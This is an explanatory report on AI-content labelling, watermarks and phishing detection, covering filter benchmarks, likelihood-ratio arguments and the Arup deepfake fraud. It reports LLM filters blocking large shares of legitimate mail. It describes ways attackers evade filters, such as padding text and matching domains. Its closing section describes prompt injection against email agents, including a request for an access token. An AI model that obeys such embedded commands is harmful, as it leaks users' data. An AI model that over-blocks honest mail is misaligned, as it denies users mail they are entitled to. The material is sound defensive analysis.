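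| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled, September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |

Instagram's jump is striking, but the two audits used different tools and the second was tiny. Indicator also found that the result depended on the device used to upload. Some labels on Instagram and YouTube appear only in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

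Missing marks explain only some of the failures, since 15 of the 17 files in the September test contained machine-readable signals. OpenAI's files had ordinary metadata, content credentials and a SynthID watermark, yet TikTok and YouTube labelled none of them. Sometimes the platform doesn't read the field that the generator fills in. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, found this mismatch in Indicator's March results. Meta AI recorded the use of AI in a standard photo-metadata field that Instagram recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. In the September test, TikTok labelled the only Meta AI image.

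Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts again where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original signals had disappeared, except those that Google's and OpenAI's tools could detect. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the file. If someone saved a labelled video from another platform and posted it elsewhere, the file would usually contain no record of the label.

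To see what users encounter, three of the researchers then examined 500 public posts, mostly from searches on topics such as war, floods and elections, and identified the realistic fakes by eye. Platforms had labelled only 33% of these fakes, which had a median of 160,000 views. That percentage is rough because judging fakes by eye is error-prone. Still, a lower figure than the 61% in the upload test makes sense, because those uploads came straight from well-known tools, whereas a fake in circulation may have come from anywhere and passed through several apps.

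### What a missing mark means, and what a valid one means

A missing mark is therefore very weak evidence of human authorship. The content may have lost its mark or never had one. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model and is difficult to enforce on open models, which anyone can download and run. A phishing gang can run such a model with the watermark switched off. Google warns on its help page for the SynthID detector that a negative result doesn't entirely rule out AI.

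C2PA acknowledges that a valid credential doesn't show that the content is true. A camera could correctly sign a photograph of a staged accident, or of a flood in another country that somebody later captions as local. A text watermark may identify only the model. InfoQ reports that Claude's watermark doesn't encode the customer's identity, so it can't distinguish a bank's notice from a thief's imitation if Claude drafted both.

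The signed history may also be incomplete. The standard lets the signer leave out the statement about AI, so someone can run an AI-generated image through ordinary editing software and, without breaking the cryptography, get a valid credential that presents it as human work. If the pixels still contain a watermark, both checks pass but contradict each other about whether the image came from AI.

Watermarks can also end up on a person's own work. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's watermark also applies to text that the model only proofread. In a green-list scheme such a mark would probably be faint, since proofreading leaves the model little choice of words, but a heavier edit of a person's own letter could well trigger a detection. Image watermarks are similarly ambiguous. The SynthID detector reports that AI "edited or generated"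 a file, but does not distinguish between the two. A politician who wants to discredit a genuine photograph could have an AI tool retouch a corner of it, circulate that copy and point to the detector's result.

Forgers can also imitate a text watermark by studying enough marked output to learn which tokens the watermark makes more likely. People whose own work is mislabelled as AI may have no way to appeal. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo offered one.

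### The case for marking anyway

Defenders of watermarks can concede most of this, because a watermark can be useful without stopping determined criminals. Many people who misuse a chatbot are careless. A spammer who pastes long product reviews straight from a chatbot leaves the watermark in place, and so does someone who posts a fake disaster video without thinking about where it came from.

A watermark found in a long text can be stronger evidence than style. The detection formula sets the expected false-positive rate in advance, at about 30 per million unmarked texts for a threshold of 4, whereas a style detector's rate has to be measured on human writing. But the actual rate for watermarks depends on the implementation. Tamim and Khan's green-list checker flagged none of 237 paraphrased human texts, but their SynthID checker flagged 10 of 184, or 5.4%. A teacher or moderator would need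 to know which kind of checker produced the result.

The other defence is for honest publishers to sign what they produce. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argues that platforms should concentrate on "fingerprinting real media", because trying to label everything synthetic is bound to fail. *Dream machine* (2026), which recounts the argument, says that most major camera makers supported the C2PA standard by late 2025. A news agency has good reason to keep its records intact, and a forger can't produce the agency's signature without its key. If the agency signed every photograph and platforms stopped stripping the records, an unsigned photograph under the agency's name would deserve a second look.

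Signed records also work better for photographs than for the messages that phishing filters handle. Freshfields notes that free-form text can't carry metadata, so a bank can't attach content credentials to the words of a text message. For email, the bank can at least rely on DMARC.

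## Does machine authorship show that a message is harmful?

Knowing exactly which messages AI wrote would help against fraud only if fraudsters used AI much more than honest people do. Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) raised a more basic problem in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. Stylometry, the study of writing style as a clue to a text's origin or honesty, has had some success with human writing because people write differently when they are trying to deceive. But a language model's style doesn't depend on its user's motives. A press officer and a propagandist who use the same model get text in the same style, so style can help identify the model but not what the user meant to do with the text.

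Schuster and colleagues tested this on news text that software had completed or edited. Classifiers could tell machine text from human text with about 95% accuracy, but they could separate true machine text from false with only 71% accuracy. When the falsehoods came from changing two negations, accuracy was 53%, hardly better than guessing. Deleting "not" from "do not share this code with anyone" reverses the advice but barely affects the style.

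Models write much better now than they did in 2020, but the argument doesn't depend on the quality of the text or the detector. A current chatbot might well notice that the advice about the code is dangerous, but it would be judging what the sentence means rather than who wrote it.

Schuster and colleagues accept that style can expose impersonation when a message doesn't read like its supposed sender. Models have become good at recognising individual writers. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. Style is evidence about the sender's identity, though, and would probably be weaker evidence if the payroll clerk and the thief in the hijacked mailbox both let a chatbot write their emails.

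### How strong is the evidence?

Machine authorship could still be a useful warning sign if AI writing were more common in harmful mail than in harmless mail. The *likelihood ratio* measures how useful:

likelihood ratio = (share of harmful messages that AI wrote) / (share of harmless messages that AI wrote)

At a ratio of 1, authorship provides no evidence either way. Otherwise, a filter can multiply the odds that a message is harmful by the ratio:

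odds after learning that AI wrote it = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a mail provider handles 10,000 messages, of which 100 (1%) are harmful. Before anyone checks authorship, the odds that a message is harmful are 1 to 99. If AI wrote 80 of the harmful messages, how strongly AI authorship suggests harm depends on how many of the other 9,900 messages AI also wrote. The table gives three invented possibilities.

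| Harmless mail that AI wrote | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an AI-written message is harmful | Chance that a human-written message is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (990 messages) | 8 | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 60% (5,940 messages) | 1.33 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 90% (8,910 messages) | 0.89 | 0.9% | 2.0% |

In the first row, 80 of the 1,070 AI-written messages are harmful. That is a much higher rate than in the mail as a whole, although more than nine in ten AI-written messages are harmless. In the second row, learning that AI wrote a message raises the chance that it is harmful only from 1% to 1.3%. In the third row, honest people use AI more than fraudsters do, so human-written messages are more likely to be harmful than AI-written ones.

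These figures assume a perfect authorship detector, and the best detectors are now close to perfect on undisguised text. If a provider in the second row blocked everything the detector flagged, it would block 60% of its harmless mail and still deliver 20% of the harmful mail.

For an AI-written message to be more likely harmful than harmless, AI's share of harmful mail would have to be more than 99 times its share of harmless mail. With AI writing 80% of harmful mail, its share of harmless mail would have to be below about 0.8%. This may have been true for a while after ChatGPT appeared, when few people used it to write letters.

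A weaker sign can still be useful when combined with others. Suppose harmful messages fail a sender check 50 times as often as harmless ones (also an invented figure). A failed check alone would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 34%. Adding machine authorship would raise it to 80% if the likelihood ratio for authorship were 8, but only to 40% if it were 1.33. This calculation assumes that the two signs are independent among harmful messages and among harmless ones. If the fraudsters who use chatbots are also the ones who fail sender checks, authorship would add less.

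### How much malicious mail does AI write?

The best-documented estimate comes from the study of malicious email by Columbia, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, described in Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). The researchers ran detectors on unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They assumed that people had written every email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they could measure the detectors' false-positive rate on real attack mail by counting how many of those earlier emails were flagged as AI-generated.

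Among the unwanted email that Barracuda detected, AI was writing 51% of spam by April 2025 but only 14% of business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee for a wire transfer. The attacks that Barracuda missed may differ.

The AI-written emails were more formal than the human-written ones, but not significantly more urgent. Barracuda also found that attackers appeared to be using AI to reword the same email and test which versions got past filters and drew clicks.

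Other security companies report very different shares. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report* puts AI-generated phishing at 1% to 4% of reported threats for most of 2025, then 56% in December and 40% in January 2026. According to SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays*, Hoxhunt looked for signs including descriptive HTML comments, which are notes in an email's code that the recipient doesn't normally see. A human-written message in an AI-built template might contain many such notes, while a fraudster who pastes a chatbot's text into an ordinary email leaves none. This may partly explain why Hoxhunt's figure was so low in spring 2025, when Barracuda's was already 51% for spam.

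At the other extreme, Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 report by KnowBe4, a security-training company, in which 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. Mitchell (2026) reports in *KnowBe4 finds 86% of phishing attacks now AI-driven* that the company raised the figure to 86% a year later. "AI-driven" could cover choosing targets or building web pages as well as writing. Estimates for 2025 therefore range from under 5% to over 80%, probably in large part because the companies count different things. All these companies also sell protection against phishing, which gives them a reason to make the threat sound new.

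### How much ordinary writing does AI do?

Calculating the likelihood ratio also requires knowing the share of harmless email that AI writes. None of these studies measured that share in private email, and a provider would have trouble measuring it without scanning its customers' messages. The share of public text that AI writes gives a rough idea.

One approach estimates AI use across a whole collection from changes in vocabulary, without judging any single text. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied it to 1.19 million open-access papers. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, whereas the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. If *β* is the share of abstracts that AI helped to write, and *every* AI-assisted abstract contains "these", then

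0.50 = 0.33 × (1 − *β*) + 1 × *β*

which gives *β* = 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%. That is a minimum, because some AI-assisted abstracts won't contain the word. Holzwarth and colleagues got a tighter estimate by counting papers that contained at least one of a large set of words that language models overuse. For full papers, the result was 89%.

This estimate includes any help from AI, even light editing in a single section. It also assumes that human vocabulary would have kept following its earlier trend. People who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it, which would make the estimate too high, while others avoid the telltale words, which would lower it.

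*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covered more everyday documents, including 687,241 consumer complaints. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* combined the results of two detectors on 5.1 million web pages and corrected for each detector's errors.

| Type of text | Date | Share with AI writing | Measured by |
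|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings by small firms | late 2024 | just under 10% | Liang and colleagues |
| UN press releases | late 2024 | nearly 14% | Liang and colleagues |
| Complaints about financial services | late 2024 | about 18% | Liang and colleagues |
| Corporate press releases | late 2024 | up to 24% | Liang and colleagues |
| Biomedical papers | December 2025 | 89% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
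| Web pages | August 2026 | about 24% | *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* |

The web figure covers every page online at the time, including pages from before ChatGPT, so the share among new pages is probably higher. The overall share has been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. AI text is most common on the least connected sites, where the share is 27.5%. These sites largely belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. A filter that treated AI writing as suspicious would affect these people more than large institutions, where the share is 11.6%.

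If consumer complaints stand in for honest mail, the 51% AI-written share of spam gives a rough likelihood ratio of 2.8. The 14% share for business email compromise gives 0.8, so an AI-written payment request would be slightly less suspicious than a human-written one. KnowBe4's 86%, set against the 24% for web pages, gives 3.6. If 1% of mail is harmful, a ratio of 3.6 raises the chance that an AI-written message is harmful to about 3.5%. These calculations mix different dates, kinds of text and definitions of AI writing, so none of them is an estimate for a real inbox. But all three ratios are far below the 99 that would make AI-written mail mostly harmful.

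Honest writers also differ in how much they use AI. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 37% of the 2025 papers from mainly English-speaking countries were written with AI help, compared with 72% of those from other countries. If email followed the same pattern, even a flawless authorship detector would flag honest people from those other countries about twice as often.

### Filters that learn authorship by accident

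A company can end up with an authorship test without meaning to. A trained filter learns whatever features separate its labelled examples, whether or not they have anything to do with harm. If all the AI-written examples happen to be harmful, the rule that AI-written messages are harmful will fit those examples perfectly. Researchers call it *shortcut learning* when a model relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but fails elsewhere.

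In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) documented a clear case of this bias from the early days of ChatGPT. They collected true and fake news stories written by people, from one dataset about celebrities and another about politics, and had ChatGPT write as many fake stories as people had written. They trained ten detectors on the combined stories to label each one true or fake from its text alone. None of the true stories in the training data came from an AI.

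In GossipCop++, the celebrity collection, a detector that used the language model RoBERTa-Large caught 99.88% of the AI-written fakes but only 77.97% of the human-written fakes. When Su and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase true stories, however, the detector accepted only 24.24% of the paraphrases as true, compared with 80.91% of true stories written by people. Its higher catch rate for AI-written fakes therefore does not show that AI makes fake news easier to catch.

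The other nine detectors had the same bias. They accepted between 31% and 58% of the paraphrased true stories but caught at least 97.9% of the AI-written fakes.

A further experiment points to style as the cause. Su and colleagues took a simpler statistical model, which used measurable features such as punctuation and word length, and removed the features that differed significantly between AI-written and human-written fakes. The model then detected fewer AI-written fakes (87%, down from 96%) and more human-written ones (54%, up from 47%). But it recognised fewer true stories by people (72%, down from 77%), so some of the removed features had been helping it tell true stories from fake ones.

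The researchers got better results by retraining the detectors on data that included AI paraphrases of true news, so that machine authorship no longer guaranteed that a story was fake. RoBERTa-Large then classified 90.70% of the paraphrased true stories as true, and its detection of human-written fakes rose to 84.46%. Results were less consistent in the political collection, where one detector became slightly worse at catching human-written fakes, but that collection had only 97 of them.

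The size of the bias is specific to ChatGPT in 2023 and to these two collections, and Su and colleagues warn that other training data could produce different results. The mechanism applies to any trained filter, including one meant to detect dangerous requests. A developer who adds thousands of AI-written phishing emails to the training set but no AI-written appointment reminders risks the same mistake.

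Real mail services may also use AI style as a shortcut for identifying harmful messages. Teesside University describes a small test in which researchers sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4, along with legitimate AI-written emails, to accounts at large providers. Yahoo blocked 90% of the phishing but also marked 58% to 66% of the legitimate emails as spam, so it was only about 1.5 times as likely to flag phishing as legitimate AI-written mail. Gmail let 86% of the phishing through, and Outlook let 96% through. Yahoo's results could reflect a reaction to AI style, but mail from an unfamiliar test account may look suspicious whoever wrote it. Sending human-written versions of the legitimate emails from the same accounts would help to separate the two explanations.

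### Do phishing filters do worse on AI-written mail?

Su and colleagues found fake-news detectors that were too hard on AI text. The main recent benchmark of phishing filters appears to show the opposite problem, with AI text making the filters less accurate. Chen and colleagues ran ten filters, five from academic research and five from industry, on public collections of human-written and AI-written messages. They used the filters as released, without retraining. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines both kinds of error:

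MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* is the number of phishing messages the filter catches, and *FN* is the number it misses. *TN* is the number of harmless messages it lets through, and *FP* is the number it wrongly flags. A perfect filter scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

Nine of the ten filters scored lower on the AI-written collections. The best filter on human-written mail, SecureNet, dropped from 0.78 to 0.53, and the widely used SpamAssassin from 0.45 to 0.31. The exception, Phishing Email Agent, rose from 0.22 to 0.27, which is still poor.

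Chen and colleagues caution against concluding that AI writes phishing that filters can't recognise, because the human-written and AI-written messages came from different collections. The collections may differ in topic, age, length and the kind of harmless mail they include, and any of these differences could lower a filter's score. A filter trained on fake bank notices might fail on fake delivery notices even if people wrote both.

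The proportion of phishing in a collection can also change the score. A filter that catches 90% of phishing and wrongly flags 10% of harmless mail has an MCC of 0.80 if half the messages are phishing, but 0.50 if only 5% are. That drop is larger than the one in SecureNet.

To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers would need human and AI versions of the same phishing messages, and of the same harmless ones. If they tested only the phishing messages, they would miss a filter that flags everything written in an AI's style. Su and colleagues came close to this design for news when they added the paraphrased true stories.

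Chen and colleagues ran two controlled tests, but both compared AI-written texts with each other. In the first, they rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages using three automated methods. The results differed significantly between methods. A filter called ScamLLM had an MCC of 0.57 when the rewriting mostly swapped in synonyms, but 0.01 when a language model had more freedom to rephrase.

The second test kept the instructions and procedure the same and changed only the model that wrote the phishing. SecureNet's MCC was 0.64 for messages by Llama and 0.20 for messages by DeepSeek. It caught 7.4% of DeepSeek's phishing, while another filter, XGBoost, caught 87.8%. But XGBoost's MCC on the DeepSeek collection was also 0.20, presumably because it flagged so much harmless mail too. AI wrote the phishing in all these comparisons, so machine authorship can't explain why the results differed.

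## How can a filter read what a message asks for?

A fraudster can have a chatbot reword the same scam a thousand times, but each version still has to direct the reader to something the fraudster controls, such as a web page, a bank account or a phone number. A filter that applies a request test looks for that page, account or number, then has to decide whether it belongs to the claimed sender.

### What phishing emails ask for

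*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.9 million distinct phishing emails reported between June 2025 and June 2026 by members of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition. The requests in these emails varied much less than the stories, which ranged widely. Promotions were the most common theme, at 21.3%, followed by invoices, account problems and romance.

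| What the email asks the reader to do | Share of emails |
|---|---|
| Open a link | 73.0% |
| Phone or message somebody | 13.6% |
| Take several of these actions | 4.1% |
| Reply by email | 3.0% |
| Open an attachment | 1.2% |
| Pay in cryptocurrency | 0.4% |
| Nothing explicit | 4.7% |

A filter that checks only links can't judge the request in the 18.2% of emails that don't ask the reader to follow one. This gap has grown for fake invoices. Of the invoice emails from 2015, which come from an older collection that Park and colleagues used for comparison, 6.7% asked the reader to phone or message somebody, compared with 46.9% of those from 2025. Such an email typically reports a charge the reader never made and gives a number to call to cancel it.

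The request may be in an attached PDF rather than in the body of the email. Emails with PDFs had much shorter bodies than other emails, and nearly two thirds of the 143,000 PDFs were invoices in a company's name with instructions to call or message somebody. A filter that reads only the body would have little to examine.

Once a filter has the text, recognising the request is fairly easy. Park and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.1 label the requested action, then compared its labels for 1,000 emails with those of two security researchers. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with the detection rate:

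F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

GPT-5.1 scored 0.990 out of a possible 1. Every email in the sample was phishing, so the result shows that a model can tell "call this number" from "open this link", but not whether it can tell a fraudulent request from an honest one.

### Comparing the parts of a message

A filter can find fraudulent requests by looking for contradictions inside the message. *PhishSigma++* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers can rewrite their prose freely but can't change certain relations between the sender, the brand and the link without defeating the attack's purpose.

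One example is an email from "HarborView IT Service Desk", which tells an employee that her HarborView Capital mailbox will be restricted unless she confirms her settings before today's cutoff. The link appears to go to a HarborView address, but it leads to "account-review-mail", the same domain the email came from. The email is suspicious because it uses HarborView's name with a domain that isn't HarborView's. No single detail is conclusive, since real IT departments also set deadlines and send links.

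PhishSigma++ first extracts up to 40 types of item from an email. They include the sender's domain, the reply address, the visible text and real target of each link, any brand names, and words from fixed lists for themes such as urgency, passwords and money.

The filter then compares items of different types, using five measures that each run from 0 to 1. They show whether two strings are identical, whether one contains the other, how long a run of characters they share, how many words they share and how close they are in length. The measure for shared words is

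overlap = (number of words in both) / (number of words in either)

The researchers give a score of about 0.05 for the brand name and the sender's domain in the HarborView email. An analyst could turn this score into a rule by hand, for example by flagging any email where it is 0.1 or less.

The example is simpler than the filter, which keeps only the highest of the five scores for each pair of types. "HarborView" has 10 characters and the full sending domain has 29, so similarity in length alone would raise the score to at least 0.34. The 0.05 illustrates a mismatch, but it doesn't follow from the published formulas.

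These comparisons produce a grid of 40 by 40, or 1,600 numbers, with the diagonal recording how often each type of item occurs. Most of the numbers are useless for spotting phishing, so a search procedure tries many selections and rates each one:

rating = F1 − 0.015 × (numbers kept / 1,600)

The small penalty favours selections that get good results from few numbers. Finally, a simple classifier multiplies each remaining number by a weight, adds the results and flags the email if the total is high enough. The largest weights are on the relations between sender and link, between brand and sender, and between the link and words about urgency or passwords. PhishSigma++ therefore relies on the sender's identity as well as the request, but it never estimates whether AI wrote the text.

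The relations also contribute less than the design suggests. A version that only counted the types of item in each email had an F1 of 0.937, and adding the relations raised it to 0.968.

### What happens when an attacker pads the text

To test the claim that this filter relies less on wording, Shang and colleagues added text from honest emails to the malicious ones until it made up 80% of the body. They left the headers and links unchanged. Three of the comparison filters rely mainly on the text. SpamBayes scores words by how often they occur in spam and in honest mail, E-PhishGen's classifier also uses word frequencies, and the third is a published phishing classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model.

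| Filter | F1 without padding | F1 with 80% padding | Retrained on padded emails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishSigma++ | 0.9675 | 0.9579 | Yes |
| DistilBERT classifier | 0.9367 | 0.7284 | No |
| E-PhishGen classifier | 0.8692 | 0.4956 | Yes |
| SpamBayes | 0.9672 | 0.0243 | No |

PhishSigma++ had an advantage over DistilBERT and SpamBayes because the researchers retrained it on the padded emails. But they also retrained the E-PhishGen classifier, and it still lost almost half its score, so retraining can't be the whole explanation. Adding office chat to the HarborView email dilutes its suspicious words, but the email still comes from the wrong domain.

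The simulated attacker knew nothing about the filter, though. An attacker who knew about it could try to disguise the link or change how the brand name appears. Shang and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

Half the emails in the corpus were malicious, which also inflates the results. PhishSigma++ caught 96.1% of the malicious emails and, judging by its precision, wrongly flagged about 2.6% of the legitimate ones. If only 100 of 10,000 emails were malicious, at the same rates it would flag 96 of them and about 258 legitimate ones, and its F1 score would drop from 0.97 to 0.42.

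Even the 2.6% depends heavily on what kind of honest email a company receives. The filter wrongly flagged 0.3% of the honest emails from Enron, the defunct energy company, but 11% of those from the SpamAssassin collection. Most of the malicious emails came from other collections, so the filter may partly have learned to tell the collections apart, as Shang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Asking a language model about intent

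PhishSigma++ only matches words and strings, but a language model can judge what a sentence asks for. To use a language model as a filter, a developer gives it the email and a question, and the model writes a verdict or score that depends partly on the question.

*Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found that models missed more phishing when asked to identify an email's intention than when asked whether the email was suspicious. An invitation to join a research project, for example, has an obvious intention, which a model can describe accurately without considering that the project might not exist.

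For a larger test, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, the sender's address, subject and body of 381 emails. They asked the models how likely each email was to be suspicious and counted any answer above 50% as a flag. Claude caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. All ten of its misses were among the 53 everyday phishing emails from public databases. It caught all nine that human experts had carefully written. GPT-4o did far worse, catching only 15% of the AI-written emails that the researchers had sent to real people.

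The test included only 18 legitimate emails, so Claude's actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 15%. Most of the phishing emails also came from the researchers' own tool, which used the same instructions each time. And Claude often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, so, like PhishSigma++, it was judging more than the request.

The older tests are too easy for newer models. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on phishing emails from collections that have long been public, and all six caught every email.

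A harder test gave worse results. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026), a model wrote 1,000 phishing emails around real malicious links and 1,000 honest emails. Eleven models then decided whether to block each email. Litvak varied their standing instructions, which tell a model what sort of assistant to be. On average, models told to put security first missed 7% of the phishing emails but blocked 57% of the honest ones. Those told to be efficient missed 55% of the phishing emails and still blocked 26% of the honest ones.

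Some newer models were especially prone to false alarms. Averaged over six sets of general instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 97% of phishing emails but blocked 70% of legitimate ones, and GPT-5.2 caught 95% but blocked 52%. Asking a model whether an email is suspicious can help it catch fraud, but Heiding and colleagues had found that the question also led Mistral to flag many legitimate emails.

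### Honest people make the same requests

Legitimate emails also ask for things, as when a bank asks a customer to log in, an employer asks for bank details or a charity asks for money. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Inputs From Artificial Intelligence*, Mithün, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) labelled 940 emails, of which 174 came from a collection of fraudulent mail and the rest from Enron and the researchers' colleagues. In 594 of the 940, the sender asked the recipient to do something. Even if all 174 fraudulent emails were among those 594, at least 420 of the other 766 emails (55%) also made a request. The likelihood ratio for a request is therefore at most 1.8, so it is about as weak a sign of harm as machine authorship.

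More specific requests are stronger evidence of phishing, but Mithün and colleagues note that even a request for money is often legitimate. They consider a mismatch between the sender's claimed identity and the email's technical details a better sign.

Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, found a related problem with websites. They showed models the address, code and a screenshot of each of 243 legitimate and 19,131 phishing sites. GPT-4.1 caught 94% of the phishing sites and wrongly flagged 7 of the legitimate ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 90% and wrongly flagged 15. In all 22 false alarms, the model's explanation mentioned that the site asked for data, which any site with a login page does.

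But the request was rarely the only reason for a false alarm. GPT-4.1 also mentioned a suspicious address and some kind of mismatch in all seven of its false alarms. A legitimate login page on an unfamiliar address can look much like a fake one, and the models had too little information about the smaller brands to distinguish the two.

One response is to give the model a more concrete rule. Litvak told models to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain, and to treat a match as a sign of honesty. This worked very well on the main test, in which 98.4% of the honest emails had matching domains. But real emails often link to other domains for shared documents, video meetings and outside payment pages, so Litvak tested two models on another 100 honest emails, all with links to a domain different from the sender's.

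Attackers can also exploit the rule by registering one domain, for about $10 a year, and using it for both the sender's address and the link. The main test included 73 phishing emails of this type.

| Share of emails blocked under the domain rule | GPT-4o-mini | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, other than the 73 with matching domains | 98.7% | 77.3% |
| Phishing with matching domains | 30.1% | 19.2% |
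| Honest mail in the main test | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| Honest mail with links to another domain | 72% | 89% |

GPT-4o-mini blocked legitimate mail with outside links more than twice as often as phishing whose links matched the sender's domain. The HarborView email would also have satisfied a rule that links must match the sender's domain, because both its sender and its link used "account-review-mail". Comparing that domain with the brand name would have exposed the email, but this works only if the message names a brand and the filter knows which domains the brand uses.

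Litvak also told models that they could block an email despite matching domains if something else looked wrong. GPT-5.2 then caught 98.6% of the phishing with matching domains, up from 47.9%, but it also blocked 36% of all legitimate mail. Some of the remaining phishing was hard to catch because it asked for so little. An email might only invite the reader to look at meeting notes, with the request for a password on the linked page, where a filter that reads only the message can't see it.

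Models sometimes guessed at facts missing from the email. GPT-4o-mini called a domain "established" although an attacker had registered it. Litvak concludes that models need facts from outside the email, such as the domain's age, the contents of the linked page, or a list of senders the organisation already knows.

### Letting the request set the amount of checking

These results are a serious problem for a filter that blocks every message asking for money or a password. They matter less if the request instead determines how much checking the message gets. A check is worth making when

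chance of fraud × loss if it is fraud > cost of the check

Suppose that one in 1,000 emails announcing a supplier's new bank details is fraudulent, that such a fraud costs $50,000, and that calling the supplier costs $10 in staff time (all invented figures). Paying without calling has an expected loss of $50, so the call is worthwhile even though 999 in 1,000 will find nothing wrong. An email moving a meeting to Thursday might be fake just as often, but if the worst outcome is $5 of wasted time, the expected loss is half a cent and a $10 call isn't worthwhile.

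A false alarm also does less harm under this approach. A phone call to check a supplier's honest email delays payment by ten minutes, whereas blocking the email may mean the supplier doesn't get paid.

The check has to go through a *second channel*, a route that doesn't depend on anything in the message. For a bank login, the customer can open the bank's app instead of the link. For new bank details, the accounts department can call a number it already has on file. Heiding and colleagues found that language models gave similar advice about emails they flagged as suspicious. Calling a number in the email's signature wouldn't count, since the fraudster may answer it.

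This also covers the payroll clerk's hijacked mailbox, because a colleague who phones the clerk will learn that the clerk never asked for the change of bank.

Call-backs won't help if the thief has also taken over the clerk's phone, or if somebody has deceived the clerk into making the request in good faith. They also take time, and staff would soon stop making them if they had to phone about every link. That is a reason to keep them for requests where the possible loss is large.

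### What a call-back would have caught at Arup

In January 2024, fraudsters took about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) from the engineering firm Arup. According to the South China Morning Post, a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The Hong Kong government describes the message as a phishing email that invited the employee to a group video conference.

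Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put those doubts aside after the call. The other participants looked and sounded like colleagues. Police later said that the employee was the only real person on the call, and that the fraudsters had created the others from recordings of genuine online meetings (RTHK, 2024). Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts.

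A deepfake detector could have helped here. Machine authorship is weak evidence against an ordinary email, but a synthetic chief financial officer giving payment orders is almost certainly an impostor. But the detector would have had to be running during the meeting and to recognise that particular fake. It also could not have checked the typed messages that China Daily (2024) reports the fraudsters sent with further payment orders after giving their instructions and ending the conference.

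A request test could have flagged the fraud before the video call began, because somebody was asking the finance department to carry out a large, secret transaction. If the company had required staff to phone the person giving the order, on a number from its own directory, before paying any new account, the employee would have reached the real chief financial officer, who knew nothing about the transaction. If all five accounts were new to the company, the rule would have applied five times. With HK$200 million at stake, a call that cost HK$1,000 in staff time would have been worth making if the chance of fraud were anything above one in 200,000.

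The video conference was a kind of second channel, which may be why it was so convincing, but it failed as a check because the fraudsters had chosen it. The video was a recording, so an unexpected question to the chief financial officer would probably also have exposed the fraud, though a live deepfake might have answered.

The fraud came to light when the employee raised the matter with headquarters, according to Dezeen. That was in effect the call-back, but it came after the money had gone. A call-back rule has to apply even when the order seems to come from senior management and the message asks for secrecy, since otherwise a fraudster could avoid the check by writing such a message.

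### When the reader is an AI agent

Some AI agents now handle people's mail and can open links, send replies or give out information without asking first. Litvak points out that this makes errors more serious. If an assistant only advises its user and misses a phishing email, the user may still notice it, but if the agent makes the decision, the attack has already succeeded by the time the user could step in.

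An agent receives its user's instructions and the text of incoming emails through the same input, but only the user is entitled to give it commands. Some attackers put commands for the software in an email, a technique known as prompt injection. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.1 label their phishing collection, they guarded against this by instructing the model to treat each email only as content to classify and not to follow any instructions in it.

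That boundary is harder to keep when an email sounds like part of the user's normal work. Tan and colleagues excluded blatant commands and tested agents on plausible requests. In one example, a "senior integration architect" thanks the recipient for an update on a joint project and asks for the access token to a data system, so that everything is ready for Monday. An agent can try to verify that the architect is real, but even a genuine colleague may not be entitled to the token. The agent has to determine whether its user has authorised it to give this person the token.

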